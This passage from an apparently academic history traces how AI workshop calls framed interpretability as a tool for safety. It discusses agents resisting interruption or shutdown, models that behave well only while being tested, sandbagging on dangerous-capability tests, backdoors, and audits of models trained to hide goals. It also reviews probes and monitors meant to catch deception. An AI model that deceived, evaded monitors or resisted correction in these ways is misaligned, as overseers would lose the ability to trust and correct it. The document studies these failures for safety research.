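
The SafeML organisers put interpretability under assurance. They asked how to establish, before large-scale deployment, that a system works as intended even when nobody has formally specified what it should do. This is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument about incompleteness. The organisers listed interruptibility as a separate topic under assurance. An agent may learn to avoid interruptions by its supervisor if they reduce its reward, and the organisers asked how to make sure that it behaves safely even when it might be shut down.

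ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* workshop (SafeML) described current algorithms in its abstract as "brittle and opaque" and often "misaligned with human preferences". The organisers expected many of these problems to get worse as systems become more advanced, for instance by finding cleverer ways to exploit a badly specified objective. That makes SafeML level 3. The organisers also asked for systems that never fail "catastrophically", but they meant the worst performance of a single system, such as a robot falling down the stairs, so this doesn't raise the level.

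Krakovna reported that one of the organisers' main goals was to bring together the communities working on near-term and long-term safety. This helps explain why the same list includes fairness, privacy and agents that resist interruption.

### The alignment argument for interpretability

The argument that interpretability could help keep advanced AI under control predates any interpretability call that might have used it. Mallah (2017), a survey of safety research last edited on 2 January 2017, lists the interpretability of black boxes and "adversarial transparency" among the things to work on. The list gives no argument, but it shows that safety researchers already had interpretability on their agenda.

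Viktoriya Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, made the argument to interpretability researchers in a talk on interpretability and long-term safety at the NIPS 2017 symposium. She summarised the talk in the Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety*, her report on the conference. She suggested that developers who want an agent to be indifferent to being switched off could check whether it represents the off-switch internally and uses that representation in its decisions. They could also look for representations of irreversible states, such as "broken" or "stuck". If the agent can explain itself in words, they could ask why it took extra steps to disable the switch.

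In November 2019 Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, published an account of how Chris Olah, the best-known advocate of mechanistic interpretability, thought interpretability could make advanced AI safer. Of the four benefits Olah named, he thought the most important was a kind of audit. Before deploying a system, developers would use all their interpretability tools to find out what it had learned. If it had learned a dangerous stand-in for the intended goal, they could discard it and train another. Olah added the condition that the system isn't actively trying to deceive the tools.

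Put together, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Developers train a system on a reward or a set of examples that only approximates what they want.
2. A system can do well in training by learning the intended goal, or by learning something else that earned the same reward.
3. Developers can test the system only in situations they can set up, and in all of those the two kinds of system may behave identically. A capable system with the wrong goal might even behave well on purpose, so that people trust it.
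4. Behaviour alone therefore can't always show which kind of system the developers have.
5. The two kinds must differ somewhere inside, and good enough tools could reveal the difference.
6. So developers should look inside before they deploy the system, especially if a mistake can't be undone.

The first half is the asthma argument with higher stakes. In the third step, safety researchers added the possibility that a system behaves well because it is being tested, which no pneumonia model does. If a system might do this, more testing doesn't necessarily help, and the case for looking inside it is considerably stronger than for a loan model.

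The fifth step is the weak one because people may not be able to recognise the difference, even though it must exist inside the network. Krakovna conceded that researchers mostly examined networks by visualising what they had learned, and that concepts important for safety are often hard to visualise. Irreversibility, for example, can't be pictured the way a dog's ear can. Her off-switch example is also an easier case, because the developers already know which concept to look for. Adebayo's experiments later showed that explanations were least useful when people didn't know what was wrong.

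Olah's audit has a further problem, even if the system isn't trying to hide anything. Suppose a tool catches nine bad systems in ten. Developers who discard every system the tool flags, and keep training new ones until it finds nothing, will eventually deploy a system that passes. That system may be good, or it may be a bad one the tool missed. The rarer good systems are, the more likely it is that a system that passes is bad. An audit is still much better than no audit, but developers would need to know how often the tool misses bad systems, which nobody knew in 2019.

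Krakovna also thought that safety could help interpretability. Researchers were still arguing about what interpretability was and whether anyone needed it, a debate she described at the symposium as "somewhat sloppy but entertaining". She proposed that, for safety purposes, interpretability be defined as understanding that helps people make systems safe. This definition answers Lipton's complaint that people recommended interpretability without saying what it was for. Applied more broadly, it would exclude much of what linguists wanted to learn at BlackboxNLP.

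Her talk shows that the alignment argument had reached an interpretability event by December 2017. The symposium's organisers included the talk in the programme, but their call made no similar argument. They may have scheduled the talk after writing the call, or thought that the example of a self-driving car would persuade more people than that of an agent that might resist being switched off.

### Existential risk in 2022

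The most explicit text up to 2023 is *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* (2022), an announcement on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. It describes the workshop as the first at a top machine-learning conference, to the organisers' knowledge, to "emphasize and explicitly discuss x-risks" (existential risks). The earlier workshop texts are consistent with this claim, since none of them goes above level 3.

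The organisers treated interpretability as part of monitoring, which means searching a model for undesirable behaviour and unexpected functions. They wrote that it could be useful for "understanding the goals/thought processes of advanced AI systems". This is the fifth step of the alignment argument, and it appeared in the call five years after Krakovna's talk. The organisers also counted the search for Trojans as monitoring. A network with a Trojan, or backdoor, is a simple, deliberately built version of a system that behaves well only while people are testing it.

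The abstract on the conference site is milder than the announcement. In NeurIPS's *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety*, Dan Hendrycks, Victoria Krakovna, Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt and Nicholas Carlini refer to "long-term and long-tail safety risks", where the long tail means rare events. They don't mention extinction or interpretability. They define monitoring as detecting anomalies and malicious use, and discovering unintended functions. The announcement is level 4. The abstract is level 3 because it defines alignment as building models that safely pursue hard-to-specify human values.

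Months before the event, the organisers offered $100,000 in awards through the ML Safety Newsletter, half for the best papers and half for papers that discuss how they relate to reducing "catastrophic or existential risks from AI". Any NeurIPS participant could have read the announcement, so the organisers were not hiding their real concern from the conference. The abstract is much shorter than the announcement, but both had room for one reason at the top, and the organisers chose a different one for each audience.

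The prize makes the papers harder to use as evidence of what researchers believed, because someone who linked an interpretability paper to human extinction that autumn may have done so to win some of the $50,000. The organisers tried to discourage superficial links by requiring entrants to engage with existing arguments about existential risk or with strategies for reducing it.

Some of the organisers had divided the field into almost the same four areas a year earlier, in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). Their stated reason was that machine-learning systems were growing rapidly, gaining new abilities and spreading into high-stakes settings. Critch, who co-organised the ICML reliability workshop in 2016, and Krueger, who co-organised the alignment workshop in 2017, had been more explicit still. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety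 (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) asked what existential risks humanity might face from AI in the next century. The report can't show what they thought when they signed those calls, but it makes the mild wording of 2016 look more like a choice about the audience than a lack of concern.

### Interpretability calls from 2021 to 2023

Few interpretability calls survive from after the last WHI in 2020. BlackboxNLP's yearly calls are all level 0, and of the two texts for the 2021 debugging workshop at NeurIPS, one is level 0 and the other is level 1. None of these organisers named AI safety, though the organisers at NIPS had in 2017, so safety language in the interpretability calls didn't rise steadily.

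Safety workshops continued to invite work on interpretability in the meantime. *SafeAI 2022*, the call for a workshop at the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) conference, lists "Self-explanation, self-criticism and the transparency problem" among its topics. It also lists reward hacking, whether people can interrupt and correct a system, and the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. This places the call at level 3. A search for "catastrophic" would also find it, but only because it lists catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones.

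| Text | Field | Interpretability | Most explicit passage | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2016, Reliable Machine Learning | Safety | Not mentioned | Self-driving cars, surgical assistants | 1 |
| NIPS 2016, Reliable Machine Learning | Safety | Not mentioned | Human monitoring "infeasible" | 3 |
| NIPS 2017, Interpretable Machine Learning | Interpretability | Main subject | "Safe AI" | 2 |
| NIPS 2017, Safety Critical Environments | Interpretability | Main subject | "safety in AI" | 2 |
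| NIPS 2017, Aligned AI | Safety | One method in a list | Agents that hack their reward | 3 |
| ICLR 2019, SafeML | Safety | A topic with its own question | Misaligned objectives | 3 |
| BlackboxNLP, 2021–2023 | Interpretability | Main subject | None | 0 |
| AAAI 2022, SafeAI | Safety | "the transparency problem" | Reward hacking | 3 |
| NeurIPS 2022, ML Safety (abstract) | Safety | Not mentioned | Alignment with human values | 3 |
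| NeurIPS 2022, ML Safety (announcement) | Safety | Reading an advanced system's goals | Existential risk | 4 |

Searches for two calls found neither, though they may still exist. One was the call on the 2022 safety workshop's own website, which might be as explicit as the announcement. The other was the call for ATTRIB, a NeurIPS 2023 workshop on tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, its components and its developers' choices. ATTRIB therefore has no level.

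The gap in 2023 matters most because OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, so committees writing the 2023 calls had more reason than any before them to mention what such systems might do. A single call about alignment from that year would change the third date.

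## How explicit did the calls of 2024 and 2025 become about alignment and deception?

The interpretability calls of 2024 and 2025 reached at most level 3 on the explicitness scale. In 2024, the call for a NeurIPS workshop on interpretable models stated that interpretability can help "align models more effectively with human intentions", the earliest mention of alignment in any interpretability call found. The 2025 call for the second Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop mentioned deception. No interpretability call from either year mentioned catastrophe or extinction.

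The remark about deception is only a few words long, but it implies that people who can't see inside a model will struggle to catch it deceiving them, a claim researchers can test.

### The mechanistic workshops line by line

The call for the first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, at ICML 2024, began with the observation that companies were deploying ever larger models while people still knew "concerningly little" about how these models work. The organisers wrote that this makes it difficult to rely on a model in high-stakes situations, and to understand or correct one that shows "undesirable behavior".

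The page doesn't contain the words "safety", "alignment" or "deception". The call is level 1, the same as the WHI abstract about doctors and judges seven years earlier.

One discussion topic comes closer to safety. The organisers acknowledge the criticism that the field cherry-picks toy tasks, and they ask whether researchers could show that they understand a model by using that understanding for something practical, such as reducing sycophancy or preventing jailbreaks. For example, a researcher might find the pattern of activations that accompanies flattering answers, subtract it, and check whether the model still agrees with a user who insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The organisers want such methods to beat simpler ones, such as retraining the model on better answers, in a "fair fight".

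The call stays at level 1, although it could be read as level 3 because a flattering model misleads people about what it knows, which could count as deception. The organisers wanted to use sycophancy to test interpretability, whereas a safety researcher would want interpretability to help reduce it. The experiment might be identical, but the level depends on the stated motivation.

The wording was mild even though one of the seven organisers, Max Tegmark, co-founded the Future of Life Institute and so knew the safety arguments. The workshop's stated aim was to bring together researchers in industry and academia who had been working separately, with different notation and terminology. A text that didn't presuppose a worry about advanced AI may have suited that aim better. The prizes also went to basic research, and judging by their titles, none of the five winning papers was about alignment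 or deception.

The following year, the organisers called the problem a "fundamental scientific challenge". On the front page of NeurIPS's *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2025), they wrote that the gap between models' performance and people's understanding of them limits people's ability to predict what models will do, ensure reliability, and "detect sophisticated adversarial or deceptive behavior". They also warned that many of the deepest scientific mysteries in machine learning may remain out of reach unless people can look inside the black box.

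Reliability was already a stated reason for interpretability in 2024. The important change in 2025 was from undesirable behaviour, which developers can often see, to deceptive behaviour, where safety researchers have their strongest case for looking inside a model.

The organisers don't say who is deceiving whom, and researchers often use "adversarial" for people who attack a model. The most natural reading is still that the model deceives, which makes the page level 3. But deception is the last item in a list of three, and the sentences before and after it are about science.

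Five of the seven original organisers stayed for 2025, and eight people joined them. The new members included Julius Adebayo, whose experiments had shown how often explanations fail to reveal faults, and Stefan Heimersheim, who had just co-written a study on detecting deception. The page does not show who wrote the new phrase, so crediting it to Heimersheim would be a guess.

The organisers' two e-mails that summer are both level 0 and mention neither deception nor scientific mysteries. Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025), which opened the call in July, asked for papers that "advance our ability to use the internal states of neural networks to understand them". Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025), sent the day before the deadline, said that the organisers would reject work that downplays or omits significant limitations.

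ICML's *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026), in Seoul, kept the first two paragraphs of the front page word for word, including the phrase about deception. The organisers updated only the third paragraph, removing the number of papers submitted in 2024 and mentioning the two earlier workshops. The 2026 page is therefore also level 3.

In the proposal for the same workshop, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno told the conference that the current lack of understanding "causes significant issues for safety and scientific understanding". The proposal is the only text containing the word "safety" among the calls, front pages, e-mails and proposal found for these three workshops. The statement is level 2 because it doesn't explain what the issues are. They wrote it for the people who choose workshops, so by 2026 they evidently thought the word would help their chances, or at least not hurt them.

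### Alignment in the neighbouring calls

The organisers who mentioned alignment in 2024 came from an older branch of the field. On the Interpretable AI workshop site, they wrote that people need to understand models that affect lives in healthcare, criminal justice and lending, much as WHI's organisers had argued in 2017. They then listed six uses of interpretability: auditing, verification, debugging, detecting bias, ensuring safety and aligning models with human intentions. The last is almost a definition of alignment, so the site reaches level 3, though only because of that one item.

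The organisers' preferred remedy is poorly suited to concerns about alignment. They argue that explanations of a black box may be unfaithful to it, so researchers should build models that are interpretable from the start. Cynthia Rudin and Rich Caruana, who have long recommended such models, gave the first two talks. The advice is sensible for a bank, but concerns about alignment are mostly about large language models, and the organisers concede that adding interpretable components to these models doesn't make them fully interpretable.

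Two other texts for this workshop don't mention alignment. In the abstract (NeurIPS, 2024), the organisers write that the workshop follows the 2023 workshop "XAI in Action" and aims to connect classical interpretability with modern methods, but they don't explain why interpretability matters. The call that Yadav (2024) sent to a mailing list includes "ethical and legal needs" among its topics but doesn't mention safety. Both texts are level 0, so a reader's impression of the committee's motives would depend on which text they saw.

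"Align" can also refer to a routine stage of training a chatbot. ATTRIB's organisers use it this way in their 2024 NeurIPS abstract when they ask how developers can "best align models to human preferences", as an example of finding out which algorithmic choices drive performance. A text that uses the word "alignment" without explaining it therefore gets level 2 at most.

At the same conference, Rodriguez, Blaas and colleagues gave a more practical reason in *Foundation Model Interventions*. Large general-purpose models can produce undesirable content, perpetuate biases and promote harmful behaviours, and researchers had some success in preventing this by changing a model's activations or a small part of its weights. This is level 1, since toxic text and misuse are harms in the use of a product and don't require a model with aims of its own. The MINT workshop (2024) call, for the same event,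 contains only topics and instructions. The word "alignment" appears there only in the advice to reviewers, who should consider each paper's "alignment to theme of workshop".

The call for the ICML workshop on actionable interpretability (2025) is level 1. The organisers wanted findings that people could use, and asked for work on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), biases, robustness against attack, and high-stakes fields such as healthcare and finance. They also asked researchers to compare interpretability with alternatives such as prompting, and invited papers that question whether interpretability should be actionable.

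Contributors to both workshops went further than the organisers had asked. The programme for *Foundation Model Interventions* at NeurIPS includes the paper "Algorithmic Oversight for Deceptive Reasoning". The programme for ICML's actionable interpretability workshop includes papers on detecting deception, on misalignment that emerges during training, and on whether models can tell when they are being tested. Contributors to BlackboxNLP had also taken up safety without encouragement from its call.

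The call for the *1st Workshop on the Interplay of Model Behavior and Model Internals*, at the 2025 Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), contains no safety language. The organisers complained that some researchers study how models behave and others study what goes on inside them, so the field lacks robust, standard methods for complex situations.

The actionable workshop moved to the same conference the next year, and on the front page for COLM (2026) the organisers ask for "concrete improvements in model alignment, robustness, and real-world applications". This looks more explicit about alignment than the 2025 call, but the 2026 wording comes from a front page, where organisers often write more broadly than in a call.

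| Text | Reason the organisers give | Level |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2024, Mechanistic Interpretability | People who don't know how models work can't easily rely on them or correct them. | 1 |
| NeurIPS 2024, Interpretable AI (workshop site) | People need to understand models that affect lives, and interpretability also helps with safety and alignment. | 3 |
| NeurIPS 2024, Interpretable AI (abstract and e-mail) | Classical and modern interpretability researchers should learn from each other. | 0 |
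| NeurIPS 2024, Foundation Model Interventions (abstract) | Changing a model's internals may stop it from producing harmful content. | 1 |
| ICML 2025, Actionable Interpretability (call) | Interpretability findings should help solve practical problems. | 1 |
| COLM 2025, Interplay | Research on behaviour and research on internals have developed separately. | 0 |
| NeurIPS 2025, Mechanistic Interpretability (front page) | Not understanding models limits both science and the detection of deception. | 3 |
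| ICML 2026, Mechanistic Interpretability (proposal) | Not understanding models causes problems for safety and science. | 2 |
| ICML 2026, Mechanistic Interpretability (front page) | The organisers repeat the reasons from 2025. | 3 |
| COLM 2026, Actionable Interpretability (front page) | Interpretability should bring concrete improvements, including in alignment. | 2 |

### Can a probe catch a model deceiving people?

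If a model's activations differ when it is deceiving someone, a program that reads them could flag the deception even when the model's words look innocent. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai, Heimersheim and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.3 70B, a language model whose weights Meta had released.

A linear probe is the simplest of the classifiers that linguists train on activations. It scores each token (a word or part of a word) by taking a weighted sum of the activations. The experimenters averaged the scores over a whole reply and treated a high average as a sign of deception.

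Researchers trained probes on two kinds of example: simple factual statements that the model processed after being told to be honest or dishonest, and questions that it answered in short role-playing scenarios. They then tested whether the probes still worked in more realistic situations. In one, the model played a stock trader who acts on an illegal tip and hides this from the manager. In another, it deliberately did badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

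The best probe scored between 0.96 and 0.999, depending on the test, on the same ranking measure as the pneumonia models, where guessing would score 0.5. When the experimenters set the probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary conversations unrelated to deception, it caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive replies.

These results are impressive for such a simple method, but a 1% false alarm rate is high if deception is rare. Suppose a model sends a million replies a day and 100 of them are deceptive. The probe would flag nearly all of the 100, but also about 10,000 honest replies, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues called probes promising but concluded that they did not yet perform well enough to be a robust defence.

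The tests were also easier than the case that worries safety researchers. The experimenters set up situations that led the model to deceive, and nothing in the tests pushed it to hide its activations from a probe. A probe trained on instructions to lie might also respond to the subject of lying, and so flag a novelist's request for a dishonest character.

Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim presented *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* at the actionable workshop in 2025. They compared a monitor given only the text with one also given scores from a probe that reads the model's activations. They described the improvement as weak but encouraging, so reading the activations may not add much to reading the text.

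The probe also didn't need any reverse engineering. At ICML in 2024, the organisers had named linear probing as one of the baselines that mechanistic interpretability should beat in a fair comparison. A year later, linear probes provided some of the best evidence for the organisers' remark about deception. That evidence shows the value of having access to a model's internals, which a developer needs to run a probe, more than the value of understanding them. The organisers' broader 2025 definition, using internal states to understand networks, fits probes better than their 2024 definition, which required reverse engineering the network's algorithms.

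A more basic problem is that it's hard to tell when a model has deceived anyone. Neel Nanda leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has been on the committee of all three mechanistic workshops. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, posted in December 2025, he and two colleagues argued that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to evaluate a detector. A detector's score means little unless someone can confidently label each test reply as deceptive or honest. A model that lies on request is following instructions, so it isn't a clear example of deception. A chatbot that claims to have checked a file it never opened may be deceiving the user, or may just be producing a likely next sentence.

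This objection applies to the numbers above, though it doesn't make them worthless. The fake trader's denial is false, and the model had access to the true facts. But a probe that scores 0.99 on staged lies might not do as well on a lie that the model had its own reasons to tell.

At a workshop run by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, researchers from AI companies, government institutes and universities discussed what a good deception detector should do. According to *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop*, current models readily deceive people under pressure. If so, there is plenty of deception to study, but too few examples that researchers can label with confidence.

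### Auditing a model with a hidden goal

In the audit by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, three of four teams found a model's hidden goal. This result comes closer to the alignment argument, but its significance depends partly on how the experimenters planted the goal.

Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second network that scores replies roughly as human graders would. Marks and colleagues invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes a higher score if they contain chocolate. They wrote artificial documents describing these errors, trained a chatbot on them, and then rewarded it for exploiting most but not all of the errors.

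The model went on to exploit some of the errors that Marks and colleagues had never rewarded, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just separate habits. They also trained it not to admit this aim when asked.

The teams had three days. One of their interpretability tools was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" drawn from a very large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept. An investigator who gets a suspicious reply, such as a savoury recipe with chocolate in it, can see which features were active and look for other texts that activate them. If those texts are articles about errors in reward models, the investigator has a good lead.

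This is the kind of audit that Chris Olah had hoped for in 2019, and it is better evidence than the probe study in one respect, because nobody had told the teams what to look for. But the model's aim came from documents that the successful teams could search, and if a model developed a bad aim by accident, there might be no such documents. The teams also knew that their model was worth investigating, whereas a company auditing a new product doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

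### Nanda's objection

Nanda (2025) published *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* in May 2025, about two months before the NeurIPS call opened. He argued against the hope that interpretability would be the one dependable way to detect deception, and he didn't expect current research to produce highly reliable methods for judging whether very capable systems are safe.

One of Nanda's reasons is that the tools are imprecise. A sparse autoencoder reproduces a model's activations only approximately, and nobody knows what is in the part it leaves out. Another is that it is hard to show a model has no mechanism for deception, because an investigator who finds none may have used the wrong tool or looked in the wrong place. Nanda was also sceptical about judging capable systems by their behaviour alone.

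He therefore recommended combining several imperfect methods, including interpretability. Researchers could change a model's activations to suppress its representation of being in a test, then observe how it behaves. They could also use interpretability to investigate strange behaviour, or to form hypotheses and check them by other means. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he called himself a convert to probes, which he described as a "really boring technique" that works.

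The remark on the NeurIPS front page is compatible with this. The organisers wrote that a lack of understanding limits people's ability to detect deception. They did not write that understanding would guarantee detection, though someone skimming the page could easily miss the difference.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had been more hopeful. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he wrote that the company aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. He and Nanda disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest, because a method that finds most problems is what a portfolio of methods needs. But finding most problems isn't enough if the method misses a model that is good at deception.

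A portfolio of methods helps more when the methods fail on different systems. Suppose a behavioural test and a probe each miss one bad system in ten. If their failures are unrelated, one bad system in a hundred gets past both, but if they miss the same systems, the second method adds nothing. The chance that their failures differ is perhaps the best argument for including interpretability, since a model that recognises a test may change its behaviour without changing what a probe detects. Nobody has shown that this holds for a capable model with an incentive to evade both methods.

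### Pragmatic and ambitious aims

Nanda's team lowered its expectations after trying, in early 2025, to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Probes built on sparse autoencoder features did worse than ordinary linear probes, so the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

In December 2025, Nanda's post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made the change of direction public. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk about the post, described a shift away from completely reverse engineering models and towards work that researchers can check on today's models. Nanda's main example was Anthropic's research on a Claude Sonnet model that could recognise tests, where adding a vector to the activations had worked better than more complex methods. He wanted researchers to choose tasks that stand in for a real safety goal and have an objective measure of success.

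*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, which he and three colleagues presented at the actionable workshop, gives an example of such a task. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, as in the game Taboo. Investigators then try to find the word, and their answer can be checked, so a plausible story can't be mistaken for a result. Both interpretability and black-box methods found the word, so the paper is fair evidence that interpretability works, but it doesn't show that interpretability is necessary.

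Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older aim a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He thought that understanding mechanisms makes it much easier to choose between hypotheses that predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is scheming. He compared this to using a proper debugger instead of guessing from printed messages. He also expected real understanding to hold up better when circumstances change. As a sign of progress, he cited his work with colleagues training small networks with most of their weights set to zero, which makes the circuits much simpler to read.

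So far the pragmatists have the better evidence, since simple methods have repeatedly matched or beaten complicated ones. But all these comparisons used problems where researchers knew the answer, usually because they had planted it. Deception is hard to label, which hurts probes most because they learn from labelled examples. If nobody can produce genuine examples of a model scheming, researchers may have to recognise the mechanism without them, which requires the understanding Gao wants. His networks are still far smaller and simpler than the models people worry about.

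People outside the safety debate were arguing about usefulness too. *Is interpretability for control or for science*, an attendee's account of the 2025 actionable workshop, describes a panel answering a question whose premise was that other researchers often find interpretability "not that useful". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), which draws partly on discussions at that workshop, argues for judging the research by the decisions and improvements it makes possible outside the field. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the programme of the 2026 mechanistic workshop around the debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches.

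A larger test in 2026 gave the pragmatists more support. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, in each of 56 language models and trained the models not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each model with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, particularly ones that used another model to generate many different prompts. Some tools that worked well on their own didn't help the agent, so a human investigator might have got more out of them. The agent also exposed models more easily when they had learned their behaviour from artificial documents rather than demonstrations. Marks and colleagues had used artificial documents too, so their teams may have had an easier kind of model to audit.

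## Did organisers give other reasons outside the calls?

The organisers of the mechanistic interpretability workshops were more open about safety in interviews and panel titles than in their calls. They also said that workshops help a young field gain respect and recruits, a reason they had left out of the calls. WHI's organisers, included here for comparison, gave much the same reasons wherever they wrote.

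Why would someone write a mild call and be franker elsewhere? There are four plausible explanations, each with its own predictions:

- **Audience:** organisers give readers whatever reason those readers care about. Texts for safety researchers should then be more explicit than texts for other machine-learning researchers.
- **Selection:** organisers tone down their wording to win a place at a conference. Proposals should then be the mildest texts, and organisers who need nobody's approval should write freely.
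- **A mixed community:** organisers avoid reasons that might put off some of the people they want to attend. Calls should be broad and welcoming, while panels and personal statements are more specific.
- **Disagreement:** the organisers themselves differ about why the work matters, so they put only what they all accept into a joint text. Their personal statements should conflict.

### A proposal, a call and a dinner

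The fullest record comes from the first workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision, held at CVPR in 2025. Tamar Rott Shaham posted a funding request on Manifund that appears to be the organisers' original proposal to the conference. It covers the workshop's topics, its relevance beyond CVPR, ethical considerations, earlier workshops and possible partner workshops, in the same order as the chairs asked about them in CVPR's *Call for Workshop Proposals*.

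In this text, the organisers wrote that AI models were entering healthcare, driving and security, and that people need to understand these models to eliminate bias, harmful content and hallucinations. They argued that vision models became less transparent, and so less trustworthy, when researchers stopped designing visual features by hand and began training on large datasets. Under ethics, they reported no concerns and said interpretability would let people "audit models for unsafe behavior like bias and hallucination". They also gave scientific reasons, such as discovering the algorithms that networks use for vision.

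In the workshop's public call, the organisers kept the proposal's list of topics almost word for word but dropped its paragraphs about why the work matters. Safety appears only in a question about how to edit a model to make it "more safe, less biased". On the workshop's front page, the organisers used only the proposal's opening, about what researchers might learn about visual processing. The conference's listing, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* (Rott Shaham, Gandelsman and colleagues), gives no reason.

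The proposal is the frankest of these texts, though it should be the mildest if organisers tone down their wording to get selected. The chairs had told applicants that they expected proposals to explain the potential impact of their topics, and had encouraged workshops on social impact. The organisers probably wrote about impact because they were asked to, then saw no need to repeat it to people who were already interested.

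They also tried to explain why most interpretability workshops are about language models, writing that natural language processing is traditionally "closely related to safety". That treats safety as a field, which just qualifies for level 2, but the historical claim is doubtful. BlackboxNLP's organisers never mentioned safety in their calls. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount in *Mechanistic?* that Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work on image models. His colleagues turned to language models in 2021, so the vision workshop was, in a sense, applying the method to the kind of model it began with.

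The plainest statement about safety on the Manifund page comes from Neel Nanda, who wasn't an organiser of this workshop. He is a regrantor on the site, which means he has a budget to give to projects he chooses, and he had suggested that the organisers apply. In a comment, he called mechanistic interpretability "an impactful field of safety" and said he cared about "there being a thriving academic field". He thought workshops were a cheap way to start collaborations and introduce junior people to senior ones. He noted that the workshop would happen even without his money, which was for extras such as dinners. Rott Shaham said that a social dinner was important. Manifund's records show a single donation of $1,500.

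So the organisers saw the workshop as a contribution to vision science, while a donor saw it as an investment in safety. Nothing suggests that the organisers were hiding the donor's reason, and when two of them returned to CVPR the next year, they moved the workshop further toward science. They called it *How Do Vision Models Work?* (Rott Shaham and Dravid, 2026), dropping the word "mechanistic" from the title. Its front page describes a move from mechanistic analysis to "a broader scientific study". The 2026 call kept the old topics, including the question about safer models, and added how models generalise and whether they learn circuits like those in the brain.

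### What Nanda told other audiences

Nanda, an organiser of the ICML 2024 workshop, announced it on the Alignment Forum. The announcement contains no safety reason and would be level 0, even though people go to the forum to read about safety. If organisers simply matched their reasons to their readers, the announcement should have included one. Nanda was excited because the workshop was a "lagging indicator" of legitimacy, meaning that academics had begun to accept the field before they gave it a workshop. He also saw it as a chance for "field building", the alignment community's term for attracting and connecting researchers.

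The audience explanation could still account for the lack of safety language in the announcement, since alignment researchers probably don't need to be told why interpretability matters to safety. But if safety language and its absence both count as evidence of tailoring, nothing organisers wrote could count against the explanation. The announcement supports a narrower version, in which organisers tell each audience something it doesn't already know, in this case that academics were interested.

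He was much more explicit in his interview with 80,000 Hours. The host asked how interpretability would help if artificial general intelligence arrived around 2030 and companies were rushing to deploy it. Nanda said he was most convinced by a simple argument: people are probably safer if they understand a potentially dangerous thing than if they don't. He then described how interpretability could help at several stages:

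1. **Testing:** a developer could look inside a finished system as well as watch how it behaves.
2. **Making other tests more reliable:** interpretability tools might reveal or suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested.
3. **Monitoring:** after release, probes could look for signs of sabotage or deception in every conversation. They have to be cheap, because a monitor that doubled the cost of running Google's Gemini would double the budget.
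4. **Investigating incidents:** a suspicious action doesn't prove bad intent. Nanda's team examined a model that seemed to be trying to preserve itself, and concluded that it was just confused.

The interview is level 3, two levels above the ICML 2024 call. It took place after that call, and Nanda says in it that his views had changed, so it isn't direct evidence of what he thought in early 2024. A 2023 podcast by the Future of Life Institute, which Saphra and Wiegreffe cite, is better evidence. Its title is "Neel Nanda on Avoiding an AI Catastrophe with Mechanistic Interpretability". The institute may have chosen the title, but Nanda was evidently willing to discuss catastrophe in public the year before he helped to write a call about "undesirable behavior".

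He also had motives besides safety. He told 80,000 Hours that he had entered the field after hearing that neural networks were inscrutable, which he found "extremely depressing", and then seeing Olah's evidence that they weren't. He spoke with obvious pleasure about finding that a small network had learned to do a kind of addition using trigonometry. A call that appealed only to science would have reflected some of his real reasons but omitted safety.

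Four of the seven ICML organisers (Nanda, Max Tegmark, Atticus Geiger and Mor Geva) also contributed to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a long review by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025). The reasons it gives for interpretability are monitoring AI systems, controlling them, having good grounds to trust them, and learning from them as scientists. The safety organisation Apollo Research put the review together on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. The review has more than two dozen authors. Like a call, it is a joint text, but it is much longer, and the organisers used the extra space to include everyone's reasons.

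### A workshop that no conference selected

Tegmark and David Bau were the senior organisers of the New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop (NEMI), a one-day meeting at Northeastern University in Boston on 19 August 2024. It was a regional event outside the big conferences, so the organisers didn't need workshop chairs to accept it. If organisers left safety out of other calls to get their workshops accepted, NEMI's organisers should have been more open about safety in theirs.

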